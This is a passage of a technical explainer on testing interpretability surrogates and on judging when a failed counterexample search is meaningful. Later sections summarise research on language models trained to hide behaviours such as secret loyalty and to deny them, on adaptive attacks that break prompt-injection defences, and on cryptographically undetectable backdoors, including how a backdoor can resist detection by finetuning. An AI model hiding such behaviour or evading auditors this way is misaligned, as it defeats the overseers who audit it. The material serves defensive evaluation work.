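Hadad and colleagues used a verifier while building circuits, not only to check them afterwards. They started with the whole network and went through its components one by one, removing each component if the remaining circuit still matched the network. They ran this procedure with two different tests:

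- The sampling version compared the circuit and the network on three images of the same class.
- The certified version had the verifier prove that they matched on those three images and on every image within a small distance of them.

In both versions, the components outside the circuit output zero. For the classifiers, the circuit's logit for the correct class had to stay within a fixed tolerance of the network's. The verifier then checked the finished sampling-based circuits over the same neighbourhoods.

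| Network's task | Components | Size, sampling | Sampling circuits that held | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The sampling version took less than a second on average. All the certified circuits held, as they had to, because each had already passed the same test while being built. The more informative results are how often the sampling circuits failed and how few components the certified ones added, between 2% and 26%. The neighbourhoods were also tiny, and on photographs and traffic signs people can hardly see the changes they allow.

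Comparing outputs on three images is a weak baseline. A gradient search around those images would probably have exposed many of the failures in seconds, and the study doesn't compare the certified circuits with circuits built using such a search. The figures also leave out the 1–5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

The failure rate also depends on the claim being tested. For the digit network, Hadad and colleagues tried a looser test that only required the correct class to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up. The sampling circuits passed in 73% of cases. When the test instead required every logit to stay within 4 of its value in the original network, they passed in only 6%.

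Certified circuits quickly become less useful in larger neighbourhoods. When pixels in the digit images could change five times as much as in the table, none of the sampling circuits held. The certified circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so they hardly simplified the network.

A guarantee can also cover a range of patch inputs. Hadad and colleagues run the circuit on a fixed image and the complete network on a second image that can vary within a neighbourhood. Activations from the second image replace those outside the circuit, so the verifier covers every patch input in the neighbourhood at once. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this test in 33–63% of cases, depending on the network and the ablation.

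When components cancel each other out, a circuit can pass a test that a larger circuit containing it fails. Combining the two guarantees can solve this problem. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components can't break a circuit certified against both kinds of change, provided that the patch inputs cover at least the same neighbourhood and the proof allows any mixture of activations from different patch inputs. Under the same conditions, removing components one by one ends at a circuit from which no group of components can be removed.

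The method is slow because it runs the verifier once per component, with up to 45 seconds of search each time. At 45 seconds per query, a network with 10,000 components would take more than five days, even if each query were no harder than on the smaller network. A binary search over the components would need only about 14 queries, but it gives a weaker guarantee that the circuit is small.

### Replacement layers under paraphrase

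Ladner and Althoff applied verification to language models by checking one replacement layer at a time. They used sparse autoencoders for five model families (GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen) and transcoders for the first four.

They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and in each chose a target word with many meanings. They reworded the text before the target at three levels: replacing one content word with a synonym, replacing all the content words with synonyms, and having a language model rephrase the sentence. For each sentence, they recorded the activation at the target word under every rewording and built the smallest box containing them all. The searches and proofs covered every point in the box.

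The next table extends the earlier GPT-2 comparison to other models and stronger rewordings. It gives the worst layer's Jaccard index between the 20 most active features before and after a gradient search inside the box.

| Model | Replacement layer | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
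| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

An index of 0.05 means only about two of the 20 features stayed the same. The transcoder's advantage in GPT-2 didn't carry over to the Gemma models, so it is weak evidence about transcoders in general.

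These numbers probably overstate how much a real rewording changes the features, because a box contains many activations that no rewording produced. If one paraphrase gives (0, 0) and another gives (1, 1), the box also contains (0, 1). In the study's main illustration, the sentence asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment, and the allowed rewording changes "someone" to "somebody". A search of the resulting box found an activation that removes all four biology-related features from the top eight, but that activation may not come from any sentence.

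### Bracketing the error of one layer

Ladner and Althoff then bounded the largest error in any coordinate of the replacement layer's output. For a transcoder, they joined it to the MLP layer it imitates and bounded the difference between their outputs. For an autoencoder, they bounded the difference between its output and its input.

Verification is difficult because GPT-2's autoencoder has 24,576 features for an activation of 768 numbers. The method computes the exact range of each feature's input over the box, then replaces each ReLU with a line plus a bounded error. Because the features lie between two linear steps, the lines combine into a single 768 by 768 matrix, and the verifier doesn't have to store the much larger set of feature values. This reduces computation and memory by a factor of about 32. Verifying one sentence at one layer took a median of 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

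In GPT-2, the verifier proved that the autoencoder's error at layer 1 was below 1 for the typical sentence. The bounds grew in later layers, as did the errors that the gradient search found, so loose proofs can't fully explain the growth. Errors were generally larger for GPT-2's transcoders, which have to reproduce a computation instead of copying their input.

The gap between the bounds from search and from proof widened when the region grew. The table gives the median bounds for layer 1 of the Llama autoencoder, which has 131,072 features and keeps only the 32 strongest on each input.

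| Rewording | Features that might or might not be kept | Largest error found | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| one synonym | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| all synonyms | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| rephrased | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 |

For a single synonym, the proven limit is about four times the largest error found, and for a rephrased sentence it is about ten times. In the last row, the verifier can rule out almost none of the features, so it has to allow for the worst possible set of 32. The Gemma autoencoders have a similar problem because each of their features jumps from zero to a positive value at a threshold, and no single line can bound a jump tightly.

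### Retraining for a tighter proof

A replacement layer trained only to reconstruct ordinary activations may make large errors on nearby ones. Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder in two ways. One added activations found by gradient search to the training data, as in the repair loop. The other computed, for each training activation, a region containing every error the autoencoder could make nearby, and penalized the region's size. The second method cut the certified limit by about 90%. They also report that the region's volume shrank by a factor of about $10^{779}$, but this is the same roughly tenfold cut compounded over 768 dimensions.

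The retrained autoencoder also used fewer features, 13.9 on average instead of 74.4. However, its median certified error was still about 50, while the box for a typical test sentence extended at most 0.69 from its centre in any coordinate. A limit of 50 therefore gives little assurance that the autoencoder describes the layer accurately.

The table gives the median certified error for boxes of fixed size, where every coordinate can change by the same amount. These results show what the retraining made worse.

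| Allowed change | Standard training | With searched activations | With penalized error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 174 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

Both kinds of retraining lowered the limit for the larger boxes but nearly tripled it for the smallest one. The smallest box contains little besides the ordinary activation, so the first row suggests that retraining substantially reduced accuracy on ordinary sentences, though Ladner and Althoff describe the damage there as slight. Repairing a surrogate involves the same tradeoff between the worst case and the average.

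They also calculated how many of the top 20 features provably stay in the top 20 throughout the box. A feature is certain to stay only if fewer than 20 others could exceed its lowest value. Even after retraining, only two or three features met this condition.

Ladner and Althoff think the original network is probably responsible for the result, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its next token in 21% of paraphrases. But most paraphrases didn't change it, so on this measure the network's instability explains only part of the result. The proof may explain some of the rest. It assumes that any feature can reach its highest value while another is at its lowest, even if no activation in the box does both. Many of the activations in the box also don't come from any sentence.

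### From one layer to the whole model

Ladner and Althoff built each box from rewordings they had run through the model, so the layer-by-layer proofs don't apply to any other rewording whose activation falls outside the box. A proof about all rewordings would have to start with the set of possible input texts and follow it through every layer up to the one under test. This is possible in principle, but the bounds grow so much through the attention and MLP layers that they are no longer useful.

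One proposal is to verify the model one block at a time. Each block gets a box of allowed inputs, and the verifier shows that every output of the block falls inside the next block's box. If this holds for every block, the proofs combine into one for the whole model. So far the boxes are too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Enlarging a box makes it easier for the previous block's outputs to fit, but it also widens the range of the block's own outputs. Tighter verification or retraining the model could close the gap.

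A limit on one layer's error doesn't limit the error in the model's final output, because later layers can amplify that layer's error. The guarantees from Hadad and colleagues cover the final output, but only for networks with 8 to 72 components.

Computing time also limits the number of cases that can be checked. At 1.4 minutes each, checking 200 sentences at all 12 layers of GPT-2 would take about 56 hours, and GPT-2 is a very small language model by current standards. It makes sense to run a gradient search first, since a counterexample above the tolerance settles the question and makes a proof attempt unnecessary. If the search finds none, the tester can use the verifier on the regions that matter most, though those regions may not contain realistic inputs, which is also a problem for searches.

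## Judging when enough search has been done

When a verifier can't cover the whole domain, the tester has to decide how strongly a failed search suggests that no counterexample exists. This depends on the search's *detection rate*, the probability that it finds a counterexample if one exists.

### What a miss is worth

Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the domain contains a counterexample, and let $d$ be the detection rate. If there is no counterexample, the search is certain to find nothing, because the tester runs both models on every candidate. If there is one, the search misses it with probability $1-d$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a counterexample exists after a miss is

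$$\Pr(\text{exists}\mid\text{miss}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

If there is a 50% chance that a counterexample exists, and a search that would detect one 80% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.1/0.6, or 17%. If the search would detect one only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.4/0.9, or 44%.

| Probability before the search | After a miss, $d$ = 20% | After a miss, $d$ = 80% | After a miss, $d$ = 99% |
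|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 17% | 1% |
| 90% | 88% | 64% | 8% |

A short rule list that stands in for a large network almost certainly fails somewhere in a wide domain, so the last row is the realistic one for many surrogates. For these surrogates, even an excellent search leaves some doubt. Narrowing the domain or raising the tolerance lowers $p$, which may help more than searching longer.

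Random testing can be very unlikely to find a rare failure. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, so if we start out 50% confident that the system has such a flaw, finding nothing lowers our confidence only to 49.975%.

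Different searches usually don't miss counterexamples independently, because most gradient methods fail to find a disagreement with no slope around it. Two searches that each find 80% of counterexamples would therefore probably find less than the 96% expected if their misses were independent. The tester should run all the searches on the same test cases and count the share found by at least one of them.

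### Planting disagreements to measure the detection rate

Nobody knows how many natural counterexamples a search has missed, so the tester has to build some in and see whether the search finds them:

1. Copy the network or the surrogate and change the copy so that the two models disagree on particular inputs. For example, train a copy of the network to change its answer when a certain phrase appears, or delete a rule from the surrogate.
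2. Make many such copies, varying how rare the disagreement is and how large.
3. Give them to someone who doesn't know what the changes are, and have that person run the search with the budget planned for the real test.
4. Count a success only if the search finds the planted difference, since training a copy can also change its behaviour elsewhere.

The two-input example shows why both rarity and size matter. Let the surrogate be $x_1$ again, and plant a difference of height $h$ and width $w$ at the corner (1, 1):

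$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 - \frac{h}{w}\max(0,\; x_1+x_2-2+w).$$

With a tolerance of 0.1, counterexamples cover a fraction $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2(1-0.1/h)^2$ of the square. The table gives the detection rate for 3,000 uniform random draws.

| Width $w$ | Largest difference 0.7 | Largest difference 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 94% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 4% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.04% |

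An average over the table would depend on which widths the tester chose to include, so it is better to report each rate separately and say which disagreements the search would probably have found.

The measured detection rate is also uncertain. If a search finds 16 of 20 planted disagreements, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 56% to 94%. Suppose there was a 50% chance beforehand that a real disagreement exists, and the search finds none. The remaining chance that one exists could be anywhere from 5% to 30%. If the search had found 80 of 100 planted disagreements, the range would be 11% to 23%.

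By the same arithmetic, a search that finds nothing needs a detection rate of about 95% to lower the probability that a disagreement exists from 50% to 5%. To show that rate with 95% confidence, the search must find all of 56 planted disagreements. If the probability starts at 90%, the detection rate must be 99.4%, and the search must find all of 511 planted disagreements.

### Why planted disagreements may be easier to find

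In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used another language model to write many varied text openings for the target to continue, and raised this to 58.0%. How the behaviour was planted mattered as much as the tool. Some models had learned it from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. On the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, the best tool reached 86.6%. It helped much less on conversation-trained models,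 and with the stronger training against confession the gain largely disappeared.

A tester who had planted behaviours only through documents would have overestimated the tool's detection rate. If a behaviour has a 50% chance of being present, failing to find it lowers that chance to 12% at a detection rate of 86.6%, but only to 30% at 58.0%. These agents looked for odd behaviour in one model, without a second model for comparison, so the rates themselves don't carry over to comparing a surrogate with the original network.

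A single overall rate also doesn't show which behaviours a search misses. When the agent could read transcripts from the auditing tool Petri, its overall rate was 30.9%, slightly worse than with chat alone. It identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

Planted disagreements can be too easy to find because they only include failures that someone has thought of, and the same ideas probably shaped the search. For example, changing the answer in one leaf of a tree does not test a search that visits every leaf. A tester may also adjust the search until it finds the planted cases, so some of them should stay hidden until the final measurement. Sheshadri and colleagues used only 12 of their 56 models to develop tools.

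Planted disagreements can also be harder to find than natural ones. A narrow spike planted in an otherwise perfect match lacks the small errors nearby that often guide a search to a natural disagreement.

Natural failures are a useful check on both problems. If users or reviewers have reported counterexamples to an earlier version of the surrogate, the tester can run the search on that version and see how many it rediscovers. The tester can also undo a past repair and see whether the search finds the disagreement that the repair fixed. If the search finds 90% of the planted disagreements but only half of the reported ones, the lower figure is the safer estimate of the share it finds.

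### Reading the budget curve

The detection rate applies to one search budget. To see whether a larger budget would help, the tester can repeatedly double the number of steps or restarts and plot the highest score found so far against that number.

If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the search hasn't finished. This was the case in the earlier table of KL under adversarial masks, where the largest budget was 320 steps. Carlini and colleagues recommend increasing the number of steps until doubling it no longer helps. On standard image classifiers, they expect gradient attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while attacks without gradients can need over 100,000 queries. Some cases have needed a million gradient steps.

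If each restart gives an independent score and no two scores are equal, doubling the number of restarts has a 50% chance of producing a new record, however many have already run. A new record by itself is not a sign of trouble, so the tester should look at how much the score improved.

A flat curve can mean that the search has reached the maximum or that it is stuck. Agreement among restarts isn't enough to tell which. If 150 of 200 restarts climb to the same score of 0.7, that score is probably the maximum, or at least the highest peak this search can reach. But nearly all restarts also agree, at a score of exactly zero, if the difference between the surrogate and the network is flat where the search starts. Four checks help to distinguish the two cases.

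| Check | Sign that the search is stuck |
|---|---|
| Start from other inputs | some starts reach a clearly higher score |
| Use other algorithms, including plain random sampling | a simpler method finds a higher score |
| Allow a larger region | the score falls, or stays low where a larger disagreement is already known |
| Replace the surrogate with one known to be bad | the search misses the known failure |

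Several of these checks come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which studies attacks on image classifiers. A single large step should not beat many small ones, and a method without gradients should not beat one that uses them. If a gradient search finds no failure near an image but 100,000 random points there include one, the gradient search is flawed. An attack with no limit on how far it may change the image must succeed every time, since it could turn the image into a picture of something else.

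The last test has no exact counterpart for surrogates, because a surrogate may agree with its network everywhere. Researchers can instead test the search on a surrogate known to disagree with its network. Carlini and colleagues similarly advise trying any new attack on models built to be insecure, since it is easy to design an attack that never works on any model. The bad surrogate's errors must be hard to find, because almost any search can refute a surrogate that always gives the same answer.

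The checks can show that a search is stuck, but passing them doesn't show that it has reached the maximum. If the only disagreement is in a corner of width 0.001, gradient ascent, random sampling and black-box search will all return zero from nearly every start, and so will a search of a somewhat larger region. Planting a corner of the same width would expose this weakness, as would a verifier whose upper bound stayed well above the best score.

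Software testers have a related way to estimate what more of the same search would find. *Fuzzing* runs a program on many generated inputs to try to make it crash. For a campaign that has found no crashes, *STADS* (2018) estimates the probability that the next input will reveal something new, such as an unexplored path through the program. It uses the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 200 independent restarts against a surrogate find 12 kinds of counterexample, six of them only once, the next restart has about a 3% chance of finding a new kind.

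*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets this number as the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources finds what the tester missed. This interpretation does not apply to an attacker with a better method.

### When weak attacks made broken defences look sound

Researchers who protect image classifiers against adversarial examples have repeatedly concluded that a model was safe when their search had only got stuck. They usually attack their own defence and report how often the classifier is still right. Athalye and colleagues re-examined all nine defences at ICLR 2018 that claimed, without a proof, to resist attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven of them made gradients useless to an attacker but left the adversarial examples in place. Better attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

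Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then studied thirteen newer defences. Nearly all the designers had tried attacks adapted to their own defence, as critics had urged, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences. The table shows some results from both studies.

| Defence | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under a better attack |
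|---|---|---|
| writes each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| the same, trained on adversarial examples | 80% | 30% |
| resizes and pads the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| cleans the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| keeps only the strongest activations in each layer | 13.1% | 0% |
| the same, trained on adversarial examples | 50.0% | 0.16% |

The original evaluation in the second row already contained a warning sign. Adversarial images made for a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack reduced it only to 80%. The direct attack had more information, so it should have done at least as well.

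Athalye and colleagues beat this defence by running the real network forwards and using a smooth approximation of the step that has no gradient only when computing the gradient. Using the approximation in the forward pass too was many times less effective against this defence, and did not work at all against the one that cleans the image with a generative model. A tester searching for counterexamples to a decision tree can likewise compute every score with the real tree and use a smooth approximation of it only to choose which direction to move next.

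The defence that keeps only the strongest activations is also relevant here, because many sparse autoencoders do the same with their features. Tiny changes to the input switch activations on and off, so the score changes abruptly and its gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby values. Tramèr and colleagues first raised the number of attack steps from 40 to 400, but the attack still seemed to succeed only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps, which reduced accuracy to almost zero. This took about two million gradient computations per image, but the extra computation helped only because the method had changed.

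The same pattern appeared with language-model defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences meant to stop users from extracting harmful answers or hidden instructions in a document from taking over the model. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success near zero, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that change how the prompt presents untrusted text let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but over 95% of attacks found by a search adapted to them. Human attackers in a contest with more than 500 participants also broke the defences in every scenario.

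Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend searches that work on the text directly. So a gradient search over sentences that finds no counterexample is weaker evidence of agreement than the same result on images.

A search can fail because of its implementation as well as its method. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attribute misleading robustness claims to unverified code and unequal budgets, and rank existing attack programs under identical conditions. A tester who compares two surrogates should likewise give both the same search budget.

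A failed search can still be informative. Two of the nine defences from 2018, both based on training with adversarial examples, withstood the better attacks. One of them still classified 47% of images correctly, and its designers had run the tests for a stuck search themselves.

The comparison with surrogates is also imperfect because a defence is designed to make attacks fail, while a surrogate is usually wrong in ordinary ways that an ordinary search can find. The comparison fits best after many rounds of repair, when the surrogate has adapted to one search method. Whoever built the surrogate also has a reason to want the search to fail, so it helps to have someone else run it. If the builder runs it alone, Carlini and colleagues' advice to switch sides and try as hard as possible to break one's own work applies.

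### Disagreements that no efficient search can find

All of this assumes that a better search would eventually succeed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, show that someone can build a network for which it wouldn't. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a loan classifier, and the company wants to be able to get any application approved through a backdoor the bank cannot find.

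In a simple version, the builder divides the input values into $n$ groups and chooses a secret bit for each, which sets whether the number of non-negative values in that group must be odd or even. If every group matches its bit, the network gives whatever answer the builder wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. An input matches by chance with probability $2^{-n}$, but the builder can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one value per group. The weakness is that anyone who reads the network can find the secret bits.

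A *digital signature* solves this. The builder has a secret key that produces a signature for any message, and a public key that lets anyone check whether a signature is valid. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many valid ones. Let $g$ be the clean model, and treat each input as a message $w$, a bit $y$ and a possible signature $\sigma$. The altered network is

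$$f(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ g(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The network contains only the public key. To force an answer, the builder chooses $y$, signs $(w, y)$ with the secret key and writes the signature into the input. If the signature has $n$ bits, this changes at most $n+1$ bits of the input. In a loan application, these could be the last digits of the requested amount.

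Now suppose $g$ is the surrogate and $f$ the original. Counterexamples lie close to every input, and the maximum disagreement is as large as it can be, but finding even one counterexample requires forging a signature. Every efficient search therefore has a detection rate of practically zero for this kind of disagreement. By Bayes' rule, a search that finds nothing leaves the tester's probability that such disagreement exists practically unchanged.

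The result assumes the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it. The input must also be large enough to hold a signature. A network with twenty yes-or-no inputs has only about a million possible inputs, so the tester can run them all.

### What access to the weights changes

Reading the weights may reveal that the network contains a signature check, but it doesn't help the tester find a signed input, because the network holds only the public key. If the tester finds the check, they could force it to report a valid signature and see how the output changes. This shows what the network would do on a signed input, but doesn't produce one.

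A different construction by Goldwasser and colleagues hides even the existence of the backdoor. It applies to a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights are random and stay fixed during training. The builder draws those weights from a specially prepared distribution and trains the rest of the network honestly. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers think, no efficient program can tell these weights from ordinary random ones. Adding a secret vector to any input flips the network's answer. This backdoor is easier to copy than one based on signatures, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract the two and recover the secret.

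*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the setting is narrow, since the networks people use have many layers and trained weights. Later work extends the idea to arbitrary networks and language models with a cryptographic tool called indistinguishability obfuscation, which remains impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that relying on this tool requires a much stronger assumption than one-way functions, which suffice when the tester can only query the model.

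A tester with access to the weights can also run tests that need no trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that, in controlled settings, briefly training a limited set of parameters on a small fixed dataset brings out hidden behaviours, even if the data don't closely resemble them. The tester would still need to confirm the behaviour in the original network, since training changes it. A careful builder can also make this test fail. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network as three parallel copies that vote, so that a slight change to any one weight never changes the output. The gradient is then zero everywhere, so gradient descent on those weights leaves the network unchanged.

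Some defences work without detecting anything. Adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers can destroy a signature, but only if the noise is large compared with the change the builder makes. A builder who knows the noise level can plan for it. The bank could also demand proof that the company ran the agreed training program and that its random numbers were random.

### Why an accidental disagreement need not be so well hidden

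The backdoor is hard to find because someone designed it around a problem that nobody can solve efficiently. Ordinary training is not designed to do this. The signature check has no effect on the output for any input without a valid signature, so those inputs provide no gradient for learning it. It is therefore hard to see how training on normal data could produce a working check by chance.

Anyone can also exploit natural failures. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this is true of ordinary adversarial examples, while only people with the key can use their backdoor. Most of the disagreements researchers have found between surrogates and networks have simple causes, such as an ignored word or an input range the surrogate treats too coarsely.

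This is a reason for optimism about search, but an accidental disagreement can still depend on a rare combination of features with no gradient for the search to follow, and no theorem guarantees that a reasonable budget will find it. The theorem does show that the source of the network matters. A search with a high measured detection rate that finds nothing is meaningful evidence if the tester trained the network or trusts whoever did, but no search can rule out a deliberate backdoor in a network supplied by a stranger.

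### What to report

A reader can judge a failed search only with enough detail to estimate its detection rate. A useful report includes:

- the domain, score and tolerance, with the date on which the tester fixed them
- who built the network and the surrogate, and who ran the search
- how many versions of the surrogate failed before this one
- every search method, with its step size, steps, restarts and starting points, and the number of times it ran each model
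- the best score for each starting input over all methods, because two searches that each succeed on 30 of 100 inputs may together succeed on 60
- the budget curve, including the last doubling, and the results of the checks for a stuck search
- the number of planted disagreements of each rarity and size, how the tester planted them, and how many the search found
- all counterexamples, including those that reviewers rejected as unrealistic
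- the code and both models, so that others can continue the search

How much of this evidence a claim needs depends on which inputs it covers.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate rarely disagrees in average use | a fresh random sample of real inputs, with the zero-failure bound or its equivalent when there are failures | rare but large disagreements, or a change in the inputs |
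| It has no large disagreement on unusual inputs | several different searches over a stated domain, flat budget curves that pass the checks, and high detection rates for planted disagreements | disagreements that are rarer, smaller or of a different kind than the planted ones |
| An opponent can't find a disagreement | a verifier's proof over everything the system accepts, or else a search by independent people who know both models and adapt to them, on a network from a trusted source | with a proof, only errors in the verifier or the stated domain; with a search, anything a stronger opponent might find |

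A proof for the last row also applies to the other two rows, as long as it uses the same score and tolerance and real inputs stay within the domain it covers. A failed search doesn't apply to them, because its inputs aren't a random sample.
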